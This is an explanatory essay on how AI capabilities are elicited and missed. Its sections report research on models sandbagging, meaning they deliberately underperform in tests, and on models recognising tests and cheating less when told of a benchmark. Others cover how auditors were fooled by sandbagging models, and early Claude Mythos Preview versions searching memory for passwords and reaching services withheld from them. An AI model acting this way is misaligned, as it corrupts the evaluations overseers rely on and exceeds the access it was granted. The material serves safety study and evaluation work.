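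Reinforcement learning can seem to bring out an existing ability or add a new one, depending on how finely one divides the task. It rewards successful attempts, so the model must already succeed occasionally, which suggests that the ability was there before training. But suppose a problem takes 20 steps, and the pretrained model gets each step right half the time, with independent errors. It solves the whole problem about once in a million attempts (0.5^20). If training on shorter problems raises its accuracy to 98% per step, it solves the long one about 67% of the time (0.98^20). The training can be described as only making the model more reliable, since it could already do every step, or as adding an ability, since almost nobody could have made a million attempts and checked them all.

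Testers can investigate whether further training added an ability or brought out an existing one by giving the pretrained model many attempts at problems the further-trained model can solve. If the pretrained model sometimes succeeds, training has at least partly made an existing ability more dependable. If it never succeeds, training may have added something, or the testers may have allowed too few attempts or used a poor prompt.

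Makers' ignorance of an ability is a problem whether the model already has it or would gain it through further training. They may find an existing ability with better prompts or more attempts. But no test of the existing model will directly show an ability that further training would add, so the makers have to try the training themselves. The EU code's standard is that companies should elicit abilities at least as well as relevant misusers could, which is therefore more demanding when misusers can retrain the model.

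### After the makers' last test

When a model's weights are public, anyone with suitable hardware, including people who intend to misuse it, can connect it to new tools, build an agent around it or train it further without asking its makers. The makers' evaluation shows what the model could do with the techniques they had when they tested it, but other people may go on improving it for years.

The improvements can come quickly. Alibaba released the weights of Qwen3-235B-A22B in April 2025, and Epoch AI gives the model a score of 139.3. The reasoning version that Alibaba released in July, with the same number of parameters, scores 145.3. The scores are uncertain by several points, and Alibaba did this work itself, with far more expertise than most users have. But other organisations also had the April weights, and Alibaba could not have known what each would do with them.

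Later models can also help improve earlier ones. One technique in the survey by Davidson and colleagues trains a small model on detailed explanations written by a larger one. It improved results on a range of benchmarks about as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would have, and used about 2.5% of the original training compute. Someone could therefore use a model that comes out next year to train one whose weights are public today. The older model's makers could not have tested this before release, because the newer model did not exist.

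Keeping the weights private reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Kojima and colleagues found their prompt through a public interface, and customers can build tools and agents around a private model too. But when a company that controls access learns of a new technique, it can rerun its tests, block certain uses or withdraw the model. Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer can publish a warning or an improved version, but the old copies still work.

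Improving a model after release adds a limited amount of danger, because many people who want more capability will find it easier to switch to newer, stronger models as they become available. It matters most when the newer models are private or refuse certain requests, because someone can then train an open model to do what the others won't.

Davidson and colleagues suggest that developers consider a "safety buffer", which means taking precautions before a model reaches a level of ability they consider dangerous. It is hard to decide how large the buffer should be. Ivanov's trend of 6.9 points a year suggests about 14 points for a model that people will use for two years, or 10 to 18 given the uncertainty. But that trend comes from companies that post-trained models for general use. Someone who wants a single dangerous ability could focus on it and improve it much faster, perhaps with little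 change in the average score.

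## Abilities a model hides when it is tested

Testers who improve their prompts and tools usually assume that the model will do as well as those allow. But a model might sandbag, deliberately doing badly because someone is testing it. The term comes from sport, where it means playing below one's real level to gain an advantage later.

Suppose testers ask a model to find a security flaw in a program, and it wrongly reports that there isn't one. It may be unable to find such flaws, or it may usually find them but have misread a line this time. The testers may have given it no way to run the program, which is an example of weak elicitation. They would probably have noticed if it had refused to help with hacking. The model may also be sandbagging, meaning that it could report the flaw but gives a wrong answer instead, perhaps because a high score would lead its makers to restrict it. Anthropic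 is most concerned about sandbagging in its tests for dangerous capabilities, because a high enough score on those can trigger major new safeguards.

Researchers can study hidden abilities without deciding whether models have intentions. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, use a simpler proxy for deliberate hiding, which is a model scoring lower under some conditions than it demonstrably can under others. An example would be a model that finds a flaw for a customer but misses the same flaw whenever the prompt looks like a test.

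### Why repeating the test may not help

A patient's temperature doesn't change because a doctor wants to measure it, but a sandbagging model's score depends on the fact that it is in a test. This limits what failures can show. Suppose again that testers think a model is equally likely to have or lack an ability. This time their elicitation is perfect unless the model sandbags, and there is a 10% chance that a model with the ability would hide it in every test. After a failure, the probability that the model has the ability is

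(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5) ≈ 9%

Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model has an ability, and a 10% chance that it would hide the ability in tests if it had it. Suppose also that a model with the ability would always pass the test unless it was hiding it. If the model fails, the chance that it has the ability falls to 9%. A thousand more failures would leave that figure at 9%, because a model that was hiding the ability would fail those tests too. If the chance of hiding were 50%, the figure would be 33%. Nobody knows the true chance of hiding, and it could be highest for the dangerous abilities that testers most want to find.

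Neuropsychologists can catch people who fake an impairment by looking for scores below chance. On a test with four options per question, guessing scores about 25%, so someone who gets only 10 right out of 100 has almost certainly recognised many of the right answers and avoided them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) applies this idea to small language models told to underperform. The models tended to favour options in particular positions instead of avoiding the right answers, so a low score did not show that they were underperforming on purpose.

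### Models locked with a password

To test whether a method recovers hidden abilities, researchers need models whose hidden abilities they already know. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to give good answers when the prompt contained a password and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. Without the password, one programming model with 7 billion parameters wrote programs as bad as those of a model with 1 billion. The researchers then tried to recover the good answers without the password.

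Further training on correct answers worked very well. For programming and mathematics, where each answer is long, a single example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. MMLU's multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred, possibly because a one-letter answer contains less information and is easier to memorise. Examples from one subject usually unlocked others too, even when each had its own password. But training on a subject the researchers had never locked recovered much less.

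Training on poor examples recovered less of the hidden ability, however many the researchers used. Locked models trained on a mediocre model's answers ended up better than that model but often far below their own hidden level. Greenblatt and colleagues think this weakens the conclusions of some real evaluations. In 2024, for instance, Anthropic tried to bring out Claude 3's abilities in hacking and in chemical, biological and nuclear weapons by training it on answers from an earlier Claude.

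Testers who have no good examples may still recognise a good answer. The researchers simulated this with reinforcement learning. In one version, they had the model attempt 640 problems, trained it on the best 64 attempts, and repeated the process 50 times. This recovered most of the hidden ability in programming and in explaining bugs. It worked less well in mathematics, where the locked model imitated a very weak model and so produced few right answers to reward. A model that ignored the question and chose tokens at random never improved.

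These models may have been unusually easy to unlock, because the researchers had first trained them to do the tasks well. In an artificial task, models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as models locked afterwards, although the number was still small.

### A contest between builders and auditors

Greenblatt and colleagues knew which models they had locked, but a company would not know whether its model was hiding abilities. It would also want to avoid mistaking a model's real limits for deliberate underperformance. Taylor and colleagues, most of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, studied both problems in an auditing game. Three or four builders prepared five models. Unless the prompt contained a trigger, Cedar did badly on many kinds of test, and Oak did badly only on hacking challenges. The other three, Baobab, Maple and Yew, hid nothing,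 but the builders gave two of them odd habits, such as switching languages, to cause false alarms. A similar number of auditors then had 160 person-hours to work out which models were sandbagging.

The auditors got one model out of five right. They correctly suspected Oak, but they also suspected all three harmless models and concluded that Cedar, which was sandbagging, was "the only model that should be deployed". One of the harmless models, Yew, was a copy of a small model that the auditors already had and trusted, with extra layers that only made it look bigger. They put the chance that Yew was sandbagging at 95%, partly because they expected it to do better than the small model. To judge whether a score is suspiciously low, auditors need to know roughly what the model should score, which is what the test was meant to find out.

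In a second round, the auditors had 80 more person-hours and could train the models. They trained Cedar on a single correct answer from a stronger model, and its scores rose so much that the auditors raised their estimate of the probability that it was sandbagging from 25% to 96%. They also cleared Maple. But they ran out of time before training any model on the hacking challenges, and wrongly cleared Oak. In the end, they were right about two of the five models.

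The table includes methods that the researchers tried only after the game, when they knew the answers.

| Method | Effect on Cedar and Oak | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the models' answers | Nothing suspicious in Cedar, some signs in Oak | Many |
| Changing the prompt | Little gain for Cedar; 8 points for Oak on hacking | Some harmless models gained as much or more |
| Looking for signs of deception in the model's internal numbers | Strong signs in Cedar, nothing usable in Oak | Some, from harmless habits |
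| Adding random noise to the weights | Small, inconsistent gains | Similar gains when the models were not hiding anything |
| Training the model not to refuse requests | No gain | None, but most scores fell |
| Training on one correct answer to a different task | Large gains for Cedar, almost none for Oak | Some |
| Training on one correct answer to the same task | Full recovery for both | Some |

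Earlier work, including *The Elicitation Game* by Hofstätter and others (2025), had recovered hidden abilities by training against refusals. Taylor and colleagues suggest that this work often used training examples much closer to the test questions. Their results with Oak fit this, since only training on the hacking challenges themselves restored its hacking ability.

A rise in score after training doesn't prove that a model was sandbagging. Baobab, which hid nothing, gained 10 points on difficult science questions. Nearly every model became almost perfect at noughts and crosses, because the opponent always played the same way and a model could win by repeating the moves in the example. Training raised Oak's score on the hacking challenges by about 35 points, but supplying its trigger raised it by only 13, so the training must have done more than remove the sandbagging.

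Restoring a hidden ability was therefore easier than finding out whether a model had been hiding one. The false alarms matter less to makers who only want to know what a model can do, since a harmless model that gains 10 points from one example is also more capable than its test suggested. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use this kind of training for now, whether or not they suspect sandbagging.

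Training requires correct answers to learn from, or at least a reliable way to grade attempts. Makers may have neither for open-ended research, or for a task that the model can do better than any person. The evidence is also narrow, because Cedar and Oak both came from the same Llama model and both followed a fixed rule. A model that worked out for itself when to underperform might resist training, but it might also be easier to catch, because it might write down its reasoning. In an easier practice game, one of the sandbagging models sometimes made obviously deliberate mistakes. The auditors caught it by reading its answers, and they did not accuse any harmless model.

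### Whether models do this unprompted

All of these models hid abilities because researchers had trained them to. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) argues that evidence of this kind may show only that models do what people tell them. It compares this evidence with research on apes and language. Herb Terrace, who ran the project with the chimpanzee Nim, discovered from recordings that the researchers had unknowingly been prompting Nim to make the right signs.

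In a widely cited 2024 experiment on sandbagging, researchers instructed a model to answer wrongly if a right answer might provide dangerous information, and it did. Apollo Research's experiment is harder to dismiss because nobody told the model to fail. The researchers gave it the goal of advancing mathematics, and it also learned that its makers would not deploy it if it got more than half of the questions right. It scored lower than it did without this information, and wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform. However, the researchers had supplied both the goal and the reason to do so.

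This objection seriously weakens claims about how often models sandbag, but it does little to weaken the password and auditing experiments. An airport can test its guards by sending through a fake weapon, and if they miss it, the airport learns that its screening can fail, even though it planted the weapon. A model also doesn't need a plan of its own to underperform in this way. Taylor and colleagues point out that a developer could cause it by accident, for example with training meant to remove a dangerous ability that only hid it, and that someone could deliberately train a model to deceive evaluators.

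#### Recognising a test

To hide an ability only in tests, a model has to distinguish tests from ordinary use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that all six models it covers distinguish the two internally. Given one test prompt and one ordinary prompt, a simple classifier that read the models' internal numbers picked out the test more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Earlier research found that larger models are better at recognising tests. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from barely recognising tests to recognising them nearly as well as American models within a few months.

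Some of this evidence comes from asking models whether a transcript came from a test. Summerfield and colleagues object that a program can sort photographs into indoor and outdoor scenes without knowing where its own computer is. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a more relevant case, in which an early version of the model was talking to a simulated user who had become dependent on it. Nobody had mentioned a test, but a tool that turns the model's internal activity into words described the conversation as "a reward-model scoring example". Anthropic has warned that a similar tool can invent details, so the exact words may not mean much.

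Recognising a test doesn't always change what a model does. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews studies in which the size and direction of the effect varied between models. In one study, adding or removing a model's remarks about being in a test had at most a small effect on its answers. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that hints about the consequences of a test could lead models that hadn't been trained to deceive to underperform. But on programming tasks, the models wrote that they intended to underperform and then produced correct code.

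The newest models may respond more strongly to being told about a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes a quick experiment, which the blogger calls very tentative, that gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task on which it could cheat. It cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same sentence lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. The results show that a model's behaviour can depend heavily on whether it has been told about a test, but they concern its propensity to cheat and don't show that Fable 5.2 hides what it can do.

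#### What developers have found

Anthropic has looked for sandbagging in its own tests of dangerous capabilities. For Claude Mythos Preview, another Claude model graded 1,000 transcripts for signs of it, and a researcher read the 20 most suspicious. In four of them, the model had found a way to cheat, decided on ethical grounds not to use it, and submitted an honest answer that scored worse. Some of these answers got no marks, while others were good enough to pass. In none of the four was the model hiding what it could do honestly.

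Only one of the 20 looked like possible sandbagging. Mythos Preview had found the answers to a prediction task but submitted a worse set of results because almost perfect ones might look like cheating. Anthropic doesn't regard this as a typical case of sandbagging, since the model was apparently trying to hide its cheating and not its ability. The audit of Mythos 5.1 covered 800 transcripts and found no signs of sandbagging.

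These audits are some evidence that current models rarely sandbag in an obvious way. But the audits depend on reading transcripts, and the auditors who read Cedar's transcripts found nothing wrong. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) also reports that several properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening.

Developers have an advantage over the auditors in the game because they know how they trained a model and can compare it with earlier versions. The rules forbade the auditors from working out which models Cedar and Oak came from. thezvi argues in *Claude Mythos* that a model would have to be much smarter than Mythos Preview to hide major sandbagging across so many different tests with established baselines. This argument is less reassuring about a single ability, since Oak underperformed on only one kind of task. Developers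 could check for this by training the model on each dangerous task. Anthropic did not do so when it tested Mythos Preview's ability to evade monitoring, and it acknowledges some remaining risk of sandbagging in those results.

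## Abilities nobody tested for, or that tests cannot measure

Makers can miss an ability even when the model hides nothing and they are good at elicitation, because they test only for abilities that somebody thought of.

A test also stops being useful once a model solves all of it, because it can no longer distinguish a model that can only just solve it from one that could solve far harder problems. Researchers call such a test saturated. Anthropic ran its model Claude Mythos Preview ten times on each of 35 challenges from Cybench, a public set of hacking challenges, and the model solved every challenge every time.

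### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not put it on general sale, largely because it was so good at hacking. It instead gave access to organisations that maintain important software, so they could find and fix flaws before attackers had similar models.

Finding a flaw in a program and writing an exploit for it are different skills. An exploit is a working way to use the flaw, for example to take control of someone's computer. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that Mythos Preview could do both in every major operating system and web browser when a user told it to. The oldest flaw it found had gone unnoticed for 27 years. "We did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities," they write. They attribute the capabilities to general improvements in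 coding, reasoning and autonomy.

The clearest comparison is with Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released two months earlier. Opus 4.6 had found flaws in Firefox 147 that Mozilla fixed in the next version, but it turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Starting from the same flaws, Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times and gained partial control 29 more times. Anthropic's system card gives 250 attempts for this test, which would make the success rate about 72%.

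Nearly all of the 181 successful attempts used the same two flaws in Firefox. When Anthropic removed those two and ran the test again, Mythos Preview still did better than the earlier models. It could exploit four of the flaws, while Opus 4.6 could exploit one, and not reliably. The test left out the browser's sandbox (a barrier that confines damage) and some of its other defences, so a success in the test would not have been enough to take over a real user's computer.

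Oddly, Claude Sonnet 4.6, a smaller model, did better in the second run, without the two best flaws, than in the first. After reading a few transcripts, Anthropic's researchers suspected that in the first run Sonnet had recognised those two flaws as promising, spent its attempts on them and failed, and that it explored further when they were absent. A tester who ran only the first version would have underestimated Sonnet, although nothing was wrong with the prompt or the tools.

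Anthropic regularly runs its models on about 1,000 open-source projects and grades the worst crash each model can cause from level 1, a basic crash, to level 5, complete control of the program. Each model gets one try at each of roughly 7,000 starting points.

| Worst crash | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Levels 1 and 2 | About 250 to 275 | 595 |
| Levels 3 and 4 | 1 | A handful |
| Level 5 | 0 | 10 |

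The number of mild crashes roughly doubled, while complete takeovers rose from zero to ten. All-or-nothing scoring may explain some of this contrast, since an exploit fails if any step fails. Someone tracking the success rate on individual steps might have predicted the change.

#### How far above the trend it was

Anthropic keeps its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which includes its private benchmarks. A straight line through the scores of its leading models up to Opus 4.6 rises by about 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that line, which is about five months of progress at that rate. Opus 4.7, announced nine days after Mythos Preview, scored only 1.0 point above the line, within the usual error.

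Anthropic also compared the speed of progress before and after each of three earlier models. Progress afterwards was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast, depending on the model chosen. The range is wide because the record contains very few models after these points. The estimate is also uncertain because most of the benchmarks in the index were too easy for Mythos Preview and so gave little information about how high to place it.

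Opus 4.7's return to the trend shows that Anthropic's other models had not made the same leap as Mythos Preview by April. It doesn't mean that the earlier measurement was wrong, because Opus 4.7 scored lower than Mythos Preview. Later evidence suggests that Mythos Preview was not an isolated outlier. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic's capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

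Five months of extra progress on a general index is a modest surprise compared with a rise from two exploits to 181. Nobody could have predicted the Firefox result from the index score, even if they had known that score in advance.

### Who was surprised, and by what

Much of this was at least partly foreseeable. AI companies had been training their models heavily to write code for years. Epoch AI found faster progress in programming and mathematics, and notes that companies had explicitly targeted both. Understanding a flaw well enough to repair it also provides much of the knowledge needed to exploit it. Opus 4.6 had already shown that models could find real bugs when it found 112 in Firefox.

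Outside tests had also shown rapid progress. Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model* reports that before April 2025 no model could complete the UK AI Security Institute's expert-level hacking tasks. A year later, Mythos Preview completed them 73% of the time.

Anthropic expected Mythos Preview to be a strong model. Early signs during training worried the company enough that, for the first time, it held a 24-hour safety review before letting staff use a model widely. The bigger surprise was how soon a model could write exploits as well as find flaws. In March, Anthropic had written that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. This was true of Opus 4.6, but staff had been using an early version of Mythos Preview since 24 February, so some of them may already have known, as outside readers could not, that the statement would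 soon be out of date.

The Firefox result would have been hard to forecast from two successes in several hundred attempts. Two successes are too few to fit a curve to, and one or two more by chance would have changed the forecast a great deal. They were at least a trace of the ability, though, and OpenAI had used such traces to forecast GPT-4's programming scores.

Many security researchers said Mythos did not surprise them. Peter Swire of the Georgia Institute of Technology told Scientific American that a large fraction of cybersecurity professors regarded the model as "pretty much what was expected". He called its announcement a public relations success and thought the harm would probably be far below the worst case. Ciaran Martin, former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, called Mythos a big deal but doubted it would be the end of the world. The AI Security Institute had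 tested it against almost no defences, which Martin compared to scoring against the worst goalkeeper in the world.

In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus also thought it was "probably not as bad as they say" and recommended an analysis by the AI and security expert Heidy Khlaaf. Marcus had not been able to use the model. The columnist Thomas Friedman was much more alarmed. Newport's *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?* quotes him as saying that "Superintelligent A.I. is arriving faster than anticipated, at least in this area".

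Other outside tests partly supported the doubters. Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert more than ten hours, which no other frontier model had done. But it failed in a simulation of industrial control systems, and it found no new way out of an up-to-date, properly configured sandbox. These failures do not establish a firm limit on its abilities, because its results were still improving when it ran out of the tokens that the testers allowed.

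Swire and Martin were mostly arguing about how much harm would follow, and they could be right about that even if nobody had expected the exploits. The professors who said they had expected the exploits said so only after the announcement. At most, the record supports the conclusion that specialists foresaw the direction of the improvement, and that the size and timing of one part of it surprised at least some of the people following it.

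### When models solve the hardest tasks

Anthropic used a set of automated research tasks to rule out a dangerous level of skill at AI research. If a model failed them, it almost certainly could not speed up research dramatically. Mythos Preview beat the thresholds on almost all of the tasks, as had the models just before it, so Anthropic concluded that they no longer provided evidence that a model was below that level.

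Anthropic then relied mainly on its staff's experience with the model. In a survey of 18 people, one thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four thought it had an even chance of doing so after three months of work on its scaffold. Others reported that it handled vague, week-long tasks poorly and did not check its own work. In one session, a user asked for a tutorial, asked twice for fact-checks and still found errors. Anthropic judged that the model could not compress two years of AI progress into one, the threshold in its policy, but it was less confident in this judgment than it had been for any earlier model.

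#### METR's time horizons

METR, an outside evaluator, has run into the same problem when measuring models' time horizons. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a time horizon is the length of a task in human working time, not how long the model can work. Models usually finish much faster than people. A model also doesn't have a 50% chance of success on every task as long as its time horizon. GPT-5, for example, had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

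METR fits a curve to each model's results. It has the same shape as the formula for ability and difficulty given earlier, with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty, and one can write it as

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^a)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the model's time horizon, and a is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If a is 1 and the longest tasks available take 16 hours, a model that solves a share s of those tasks has an estimated time horizon of 16 × s/(1 − s) hours.

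| Solved out of ten 16-hour tasks | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| 5 | 16 hours |
| 8 | 64 hours |
| 9 | 144 hours |
| 10 | No upper limit |

Near the bottom of this table, one lucky success more than doubles the estimate. METR fits its curve to tasks of many lengths at once, but its estimates become unstable for the same reason when a model solves nearly all the long tasks.

In January 2026, METR expanded its task set from 170 to 228 tasks and increased the number that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives Opus 4.5 a time horizon of 320 minutes, with a 95% range of 170 to 729 minutes. With the old tasks, the range was 110 to 1,268 minutes. But METR had timed people on only five of the 31 long tasks and used estimates for the rest.

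The improvement did not last. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that METR estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a range of 5.3 to 66. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the collection's 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. In May, METR added an early version of Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable.

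Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January that the longest time horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours. By March, Cotra expected more than 100 hours and thought METR might struggle to write tasks hard enough to measure a horizon that long. Hard tasks are also expensive. Having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialists' time and could easily cost more than a million dollars, according to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*.

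METR's later assessments relied less on its own tests. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find an upper limit to the model's abilities. METR still judged that the model probably could not reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because it sometimes misread subtle instructions and chose poor measures of success. For its September assessment of Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on Anthropic's own information, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. In November, METR (2026) relied mainly on one task and what Anthropic had told it when it called Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers.

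A company that gives outsiders information can also limit what they publish. METR had much deeper access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions, although readers cannot check much of the reasoning behind them.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (20 November 2026) that models' research abilities were also becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added tasks estimated to take people far longer than the old ones, and open-ended tasks that call for judgement. Models did worse on the open-ended tasks. For example, they fell short of people at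 scoring philosophical arguments.

#### How far off the numbers might be

Some critics doubt that the time a task takes people is a good unit for measuring AI ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although METR's scale treats both as a tenfold gain.

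METR averages only the times of people who succeeded at a task, which leaves out those who tried and failed. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that counting the failures raises models' time horizons by 28% to 47%. If the people METR timed were systematically faster or slower than typical experts, by about as much as experts differ from each other, every time horizon could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. However, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that affects all models alike shifts the whole trend line without changing its slope.

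The figures may also be much too high for ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's data with figures OpenAI and Google have released about AI use within their own companies. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. METR warns that its tasks are cleaner than real jobs, with clear instructions and automatic marking. Yet Cotra points out that AI agents could already do work that would take a person many weeks if the job was very precisely specified, such as writing a compiler. The same model can therefore fall far short of its time horizon in one kind of work and far exceed it in another.

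#### Problems without an answer key

Because hacking tests had become saturated, Anthropic had Mythos Preview look for unknown flaws in real software. Carlini and colleagues say this is a better test because nobody can have put the answers in the training data and the results are useful in themselves. It also never runs out, as a list of 35 challenges does. A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost less than $20,000 and turned up several dozen findings as well as the 27-year-old flaw.

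Such a search can't measure a model's success rate, only count the flaws it finds, because nobody knows how many remain. Outsiders could check few of the findings at first, because more than 99% of the flaws were unpatched and Anthropic could not safely describe them. Anthropic published digital fingerprints of some findings so that people could later confirm that it had them in April. It also hired security experts to review 198 of the model's reports, and they agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases.

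### Acting when tests cannot rule an ability out

A company has to decide how to release a model even when its tests are inconclusive. Anthropic faced this in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4. Its safety policy required stronger safeguards for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Biological weapons were the main worry. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could do this, but the model's knowledge and skill had improved enough that the company could no longer clearly rule this out, as it had for every earlier model. It therefore applied the safeguards as a precaution, including filters to block help with such weapons and tighter security to make the model's weights harder to steal.

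This reverses the usual burden of proof. A company that adds safeguards only when tests show a dangerous ability will add them later if its tests are weak, whereas a company that adds them unless tests rule the ability out will add them sooner.

The case for doing so depends on how much harm each of the two possible mistakes would do. Suppose that unnecessary safeguards do 1 unit of harm, counting both the money spent and the legitimate biology questions wrongly blocked, and that missing necessary ones does 100. The safeguards are then worth having whenever the probability of the dangerous ability is above 1%. If the model fails a test with good elicitation, that probability might fall from 50% to 9%, as in the earlier example, but the safeguards would still be worth having.

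Once models saturate the tests, "we cannot rule it out" becomes true of nearly every new model, and the rule no longer separates models that need safeguards from models that don't. The rule also helps only with dangers named in the policy. Anthropic's policy listed biological weapons in 2025, but in April 2026 the company noted that the policy had not required it to hold back Mythos Preview. It made that decision separately, after seeing what the model could do.

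### Looking for abilities nobody listed

CFG's *AI governance challenges part 1* compares testers to people on an Easter egg hunt who don't know how many eggs there are. Testers can't tell how many abilities they have yet to find.

One way to find abilities that existing tests miss is to have an AI model write new tests. Cong Lu, Shengran Hu and Jeff Clune proposed this in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (2025). One model, acting as a scientist, invents a task with instructions and a way to mark the answers, and a second model (or another copy of the same one) attempts it. The program stores the tasks that seem new and interesting and shows some of them to the scientist model before it invents more, which encourages it to try something different. When the researchers applied the method to models including GPT-4o, it produced thousands of tasks, which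 they grouped into dozens of broad areas of strength and weakness. People who checked a sample mostly agreed with the automatic marking.

This method can test far more tasks than a human team can. But it finds only tasks that the scientist model can think of and mark correctly, so it is weakest for abilities beyond that model's own. Short tasks also reveal little about what a model could do with a week, a set of tools and a real computer network. METR's November results suggest that this approach cannot yet produce harder tests. When METR asked models to design new evaluations for AI research, its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America.

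Users also discover things that models can do. ChatGPT gained a million users within five days of its release, and they tried prompts that no tester would have thought of. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has remarked that a model has to reach a million people before its makers discover some of what it can do. CFG's examples are not very alarming. In one, two researchers asked ChatGPT to repeat the odd word "SolidGoldMagikarp", and it defined "distribute" instead. This was a malfunction and hardly an ability, but it shows how strangely a model can respond to prompts that only users try.

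Companies can learn some of the same things more safely by watching their own staff use a model first. IST's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that the most worrying behaviour of early versions of Mythos Preview appeared only during monitored use inside Anthropic, after the 24-hour review. Some of these versions searched a computer's memory for passwords and keys, and several times they got into services Anthropic had deliberately kept from them. The review missed this partly because long tasks on a real network are hard to imitate in a test.

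But employees mostly use a model for their company's own work, and users report only what they notice and choose to share. Someone who discovers that a model is good at fraud has good reason to keep quiet. Users also make their discoveries after release, when it may be too late to prevent harm.

Testers could estimate how many of a model's abilities remain undiscovered by using the method ecologists use to estimate how many fish are in a lake without catching them all. Suppose two teams search separately for a model's abilities. One finds 40, the other finds 50, and 20 are on both lists. The second team found half of the abilities the first team found, so its 50 are probably about half of the total, which would be about 100. Together the teams have found 70, so about 30 remain. The calculation assumes that the teams search independently and that every ability is equally easy to find. If both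 teams overlook the same things, as people with similar training and AI models trained on similar text probably do, their lists will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low.

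## How an unforeseen ability becomes power without full autonomy

An undiscovered ability has no effect until something puts it to use. A model may know how to rewire a house, but the wiring won't change until someone follows its instructions. Power means the effects that a system, or a person using it, can have on the world. It depends on access to tools, data and people as well as on ability, so the same model can have far more power in one setting than in another.

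### From answering questions to working for days

Autonomy is the degree to which a system chooses and carries out steps without human direction or approval. People can give the same model more or less autonomy without changing its weights. Suppose a company wants to know why its online shop keeps losing orders.

| What the system does | What people still do |
|---|---|
| Answers a question about possible causes | Investigate, decide and make the repair |
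| Writes a corrected program | Read the program and decide whether to run it |
| Works on the company's computers, pausing before each change | Approve or reject each change |
| Finds and repairs the fault by itself | Set the task and check the result |
| Keeps the shop running for days and chooses what to work on | Set the goal and look in occasionally |

In practice these levels blur. If the system proposes 500 changes and the employee who approves them can't read code, the approvals add little.

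Models have become much better at working alone. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested them on software tasks that would take a person at least an hour. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that the best models of late 2023 completed fewer than 5% of these tasks without help, and those of mid-2025 completed more than 40%. METR's time horizons, which estimate how long a task a model can complete, are far longer for later models.

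### What a system that only answers could bring about

*Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) discusses an "Oracle AI", which acts in the world only by answering questions. Even if it were in a locked room with no network connection and printed its answers on paper, an engineer could build a bridge to its design, and a burglar could follow its instructions for opening a safe. If its makers don't know that it can explain how to open a safe, they will not have thought to block the burglar's question.

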